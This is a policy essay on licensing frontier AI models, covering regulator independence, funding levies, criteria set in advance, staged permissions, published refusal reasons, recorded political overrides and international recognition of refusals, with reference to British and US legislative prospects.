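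Splitting the work could also spread a small number of experts too thinly. France merged its nuclear regulator with its technical institute in 2025, partly to pool their skills. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, raise a related concern about another parliamentary committee's proposal for a single AI body, which they say might not understand how hospitals or law firms use AI. This concern applies less to a regulator that reviews only a few frontier models. Such a regulator could leave most testing to AISI and employ a few dozen people who are good at finding flaws in arguments. It should also be free to commission tests elsewhere in case AISI is short of time or has lost its access.

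A government that can't dismiss a regulator may still cut its budget, so the regulator needs a secure income. A levy of 0.1% on a developer with annual sales of $60 billion would raise $60 million, about three-quarters of AISI's estimated budget.

A regulator can become dependent on the companies that fund it. When Congress let the FDA charge drug companies for reviews in 1992, the fees came with performance targets that the agency negotiates with the industry. Australia's offshore regulator also recovers its costs from the companies it regulates, yet it turns down nearly one safety case in five. Companies should not be able to bargain over the money or withhold it. Under a levy fixed by law, a developer would pay the same whether or not the regulator accepted its case.

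### Criteria set before the application

A regulator can more easily justify a refusal, and defend it against charges of favouritism, if the standard was set before the developer applied. The British committee would have ministers set the standard, while Amodei would give the job to a qualified agency and names CAISSI. Ministers can be voted out, which is a good reason for them to decide how much risk the public should bear, but a company could lobby them to relax the standard while its case was under review. The law could prevent this by applying any change only to later applications.

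The wording of the power to block a model matters a great deal. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* said the government should be able to block or deter models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, says in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* that the company's lobbyists promoted an industry draft in October that would have let the government block a model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. Amodei goes much further in his November essay, which calls for the agency to block any model above a set level of capability that lacks matching safeguards, even if it poses no imminent danger.

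Suppose a model can help design a pathogen and its weights sit on poorly protected servers. The October draft would probably allow the release, because no disaster is imminent until someone steals the weights. Under Amodei's rule, the regulator could refuse the release because the developer hadn't secured them.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubt that any such rule can work. They argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model may turn out to be, so companies would carry on as before "with a stamp of approval". The problem is again that regulators have no agreed level of acceptable risk. Criteria can reduce this problem by specifying what a developer has to demonstrate and counting unresolved doubt against the developer. But if ministers ask for too little, an acceptance will still mislead people. It would do less harm if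 it didn't protect the company from lawsuits, and Amodei agrees that complying with safety law shouldn't remove liability.

### Permission in stages

Regulators are more likely to refuse a request if they can refuse part of it instead of all of it. After the Fable 5 suspension, Rasser (2026) called for intermediate options in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. A law could require separate permission for a training run, internal use, a limited release and a general release. Each permission would have an expiry date and a limit on the number of users.

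Amodei's speed limit is a rule of this kind. It would bar a significantly more capable model from helping to build its successors for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and the agency could extend the wait. Anthropic already makes its own new models wait 14 days, with an exemption for safety work, according to Freedom Bunker. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, thinks Amodei's limits would still let progress accelerate dramatically. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A 90-day wait could use up between a quarter and a half of such a lead, though the loss should be smaller because people and older models could keep working on the successor.

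Partial permission can also make a final refusal harder. By the time a developer asks for a general release, thousands of customers and a government department may depend on the model. A nervous regulator may keep renewing a limited permission to avoid a decision, as critics suspected at Hunterston. Expiry dates help because the activity stops unless the regulator acts. The NRU refusal failed mainly because hospitals had no alternative, so the regulator should also check at each stage that users have one.

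### Published reasons and a reputation for being right

If a regulator keeps its reasons for a refusal secret, the company can describe the refusal however it likes. Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA took 61 letters in which the agency had declined to approve a drug and compared them with the companies' press releases. For 11 of the letters, the companies issued no press release. The press releases covered only 14% of the points made in the 61 letters.

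Publishing the reasons for a refusal protects developers as well as making the refusal harder to overturn. Amodei wants blocking decisions to follow a defined process so that they aren't "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls" (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Some reasons would be dangerous to publish in full, such as the details of a jailbreak. In those cases, the regulator could publish the criterion the model failed and the kind of evidence that would satisfy it, and show the rest only to the developer and a court.

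A regulator that makes good decisions over time can gain power that no statute provides. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the FDA, Carpenter argues that the agency's authority rests largely on whether companies, doctors, scientists and politicians believe it gets results, protects the public, understands the science and follows its own rules. The thalidomide case made Kelsey a national hero. Companies prepared their applications more carefully for an agency they respected, and a politician who overruled it would expect the blame if the drug did harm. Apparently no health secretary publicly overruled the FDA until 2011, when one stopped the agency from allowing wider sales of an emergency contraceptive.

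Concern for its reputation can also push a regulator to move faster. In the 1980s AIDS patients protested that slow reviews were killing them, and the FDA gave them faster access to experimental drugs. A regulator with a good reputation can still make bad decisions. In 2021 the FDA approved an Alzheimer's drug, aducanumab, after its outside advisers had voted overwhelmingly against it.

A new AI regulator would start with no reputation and would find it hard to earn one. Birth defects in countries that sold thalidomide vindicated Frances Kelsey's refusal to approve it in the United States, but if a regulator keeps a dangerous model off the market everywhere, nobody finds out what harm it would have done. The regulator would do well to base its first refusals on faults that outsiders can check, such as safety tests run on the wrong version of the model. If it based its first refusal on a disputed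 forecast and the model then proved harmless abroad, it could lose its credibility.

### Overrides on the record

Elected politicians should be able to overrule a regulator in an emergency, but the law can make them do it openly. Britain has a useful precedent in public spending. When a department's top civil servant objects to an expense, the minister can go ahead only by giving a written direction, which the government normally publishes. An AI law could require a similar order, or a vote in Parliament, before anyone released a model the regulator had refused. The order would appear alongside the regulator's advice, state the government's reasons and the risk it was accepting, and expire after a few months.

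Canada's law on the NRU reactor met most of these conditions, and Parliament still passed it within two days. A recorded override therefore gives little protection when a refusal is causing serious and visible harm. It should work better against quiet favours to a company, because a minister willing to make a private phone call may not want to sign a public order. The law would also have to bar the government from dismissing a regulator for an unwelcome refusal, or ministers could avoid the order by replacing the regulator.

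Even a partial deterrent to overrides helps. In the earlier example, where a possible disaster would cost $500 billion and a refusal would cost $3 billion, cutting the chance of an override from 60% to 30% lowers the minimum probability of disaster that justifies refusing from 1.5% to about 0.9%.

### Recognition between countries

Developers could respond to a strict regulator by going to a more lenient one. Mutual recognition, which is meant to prevent this, makes it worse if countries recognise only each other's acceptances. Suppose five regulators each wrongly accept 10% of deficient safety cases. If one acceptance opened all five markets, a developer that tried them in turn with a deficient case would get it accepted about 41% of the time. If one refusal instead closed all five markets, and each regulator wrongly refused 5% of sound cases, about 23% of sound cases would fail. Both figures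 assume that the regulators make mistakes independently, which they wouldn't if they all relied on the same evidence.

A moderate rule would require a developer to disclose any refusal, and would require each later regulator to answer the first one's reasons before accepting the model. EU law already makes drug companies report refusals in other countries. The rule would help a refusal stand, because the developer couldn't simply take the same flawed argument to another regulator.

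Britain could promote something like this when it leads the G20 in 2027. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants members to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI that November, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). His four aims are human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on how developers manage those risks, and public benefit. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that AISI will propose technical standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

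None of the four aims commits a country to refuse a model or respect another country's refusal. The MPs' committee asked for more, including cooperation on model access and high-risk releases, and an assessment of treaty options. The G20 includes the United States and China, so a compact that all its members sign will probably be vague. A smaller group could first agree on common evidence and on disclosing refusals. The committee also insists that Britain shouldn't delay its own safeguards while it negotiates.

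### What opponents of licensing get right

Licensing tends to favour large companies. They can spread the cost of an application over more sales, and Carpenter has shown in a formal model that established firms may get faster approvals even from a regulator that nobody has captured. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, says incumbents with large legal teams would write the rules.

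Much of this will depend on the computing threshold above which a developer needs a licence. According to criticism by Sacks, reproduced by Hot Air, draft legislation that Anthropic circulated covers models trained with more than 10^25 operations. He puts today's frontier at about 10^27, so the draft would reach companies using about 1% of that computing power. California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26. Amodei says the rules he supports fall entirely or disproportionately on frontier companies, but that is hard to reconcile with such a low threshold. A threshold that rises with the frontier, or a levy based on sales, would spare most small developers.

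Approval regimes can also keep useful products from people. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year had fallen by more than half since the 1962 law, and he judged that patients had lost more than they gained. Others replied that the decline had begun before the law and had also happened abroad. With AI, hospitals or engineers who defend computer networks might lose out. Staged permission could give them a model before everyone else, but it wouldn't help users nobody thought to include.

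The fear of political abuse is the hardest to answer. Le Pogam calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure, because Amodei offers no way to control the officials who would control AI. The suspension of Fable 5 showed that American officials can already take a model off the market without a licensing law, and a statute with fixed criteria, published reasons and a right of appeal would limit their discretion. But a refusal under a valid licensing law would also be much harder to fight than the June order, which a company could have challenged as a misuse of export controls. The risk of abuse is greatest where the president can dismiss the regulator's members, as Trump dismissed a nuclear commissioner in 2025.

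### What Britain could do alone and what Congress could pass

Most of these arrangements would work in a country without a frontier developer if the goal is to control what people there can buy. Britain is close to being such a country, since its best-known AI company, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American group. A British regulator could refuse a release and publish its reasons without anyone's permission, but it could do little about training, which mostly happens abroad, or about a disaster that starts on a foreign server. If Britain acted with the EU, Japan and Canada, they would represent roughly a quarter of the world economy, and developers would find that market much harder to give up than Britain's alone.

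In the United States, Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. A bill would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house, which means 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Steven Cohen, a public affairs professor at Columbia University, told Stanton that the administration would veto anything Congress passed, but Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may now be willing to cooperate. Trump has ruled out mandatory licences, so a general ban on unapproved releases is unlikely before his term ends in January 2029.

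| Arrangement | What it mainly provides | Could Britain do it alone? | Could Congress pass it before 2029? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release until acceptance | Legal power | Yes, for the British market | Unlikely |
| Right to examine models | Knowledge | Yes, by withholding market access | Possibly |
| Separate regulator | Will | Yes | Unlikely |
| Levy on developers | Will | Yes | Unlikely |
| Criteria set in advance | Knowledge | Yes | Possibly |
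| Permission in stages | Will | Yes for releases, hardly for training | Unlikely |
| Published reasons | A decision that stands | Yes | Possibly |
| Recorded override | A decision that stands | Yes | Unlikely |
| Recognition of refusals | A decision that stands | No | Unlikely |

Measures that limit secret decisions have the best chance in Congress, since critics on both the left and the right have attacked the current system for its lack of rules. Supporters could attach them to the annual defence bill, which presidents are reluctant to veto. Trump vetoed it in December 2020, but Congress overrode him within days. A right for CAISI to test models before release might fit in the same bill, but CAISI would still have no power to refuse them.

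States can pass their own laws without the president's signature. New York's legislature passed a ban on unreasonably dangerous releases in 2025, but the governor had it removed. A state could go further and require approval for releases. Amodei says states should be largely free to adopt stronger rules than Congress does, whereas the October draft would have overridden some of their laws. Bullock suggests writing the strong federal bill that Amodei describes and asking Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports the bill.
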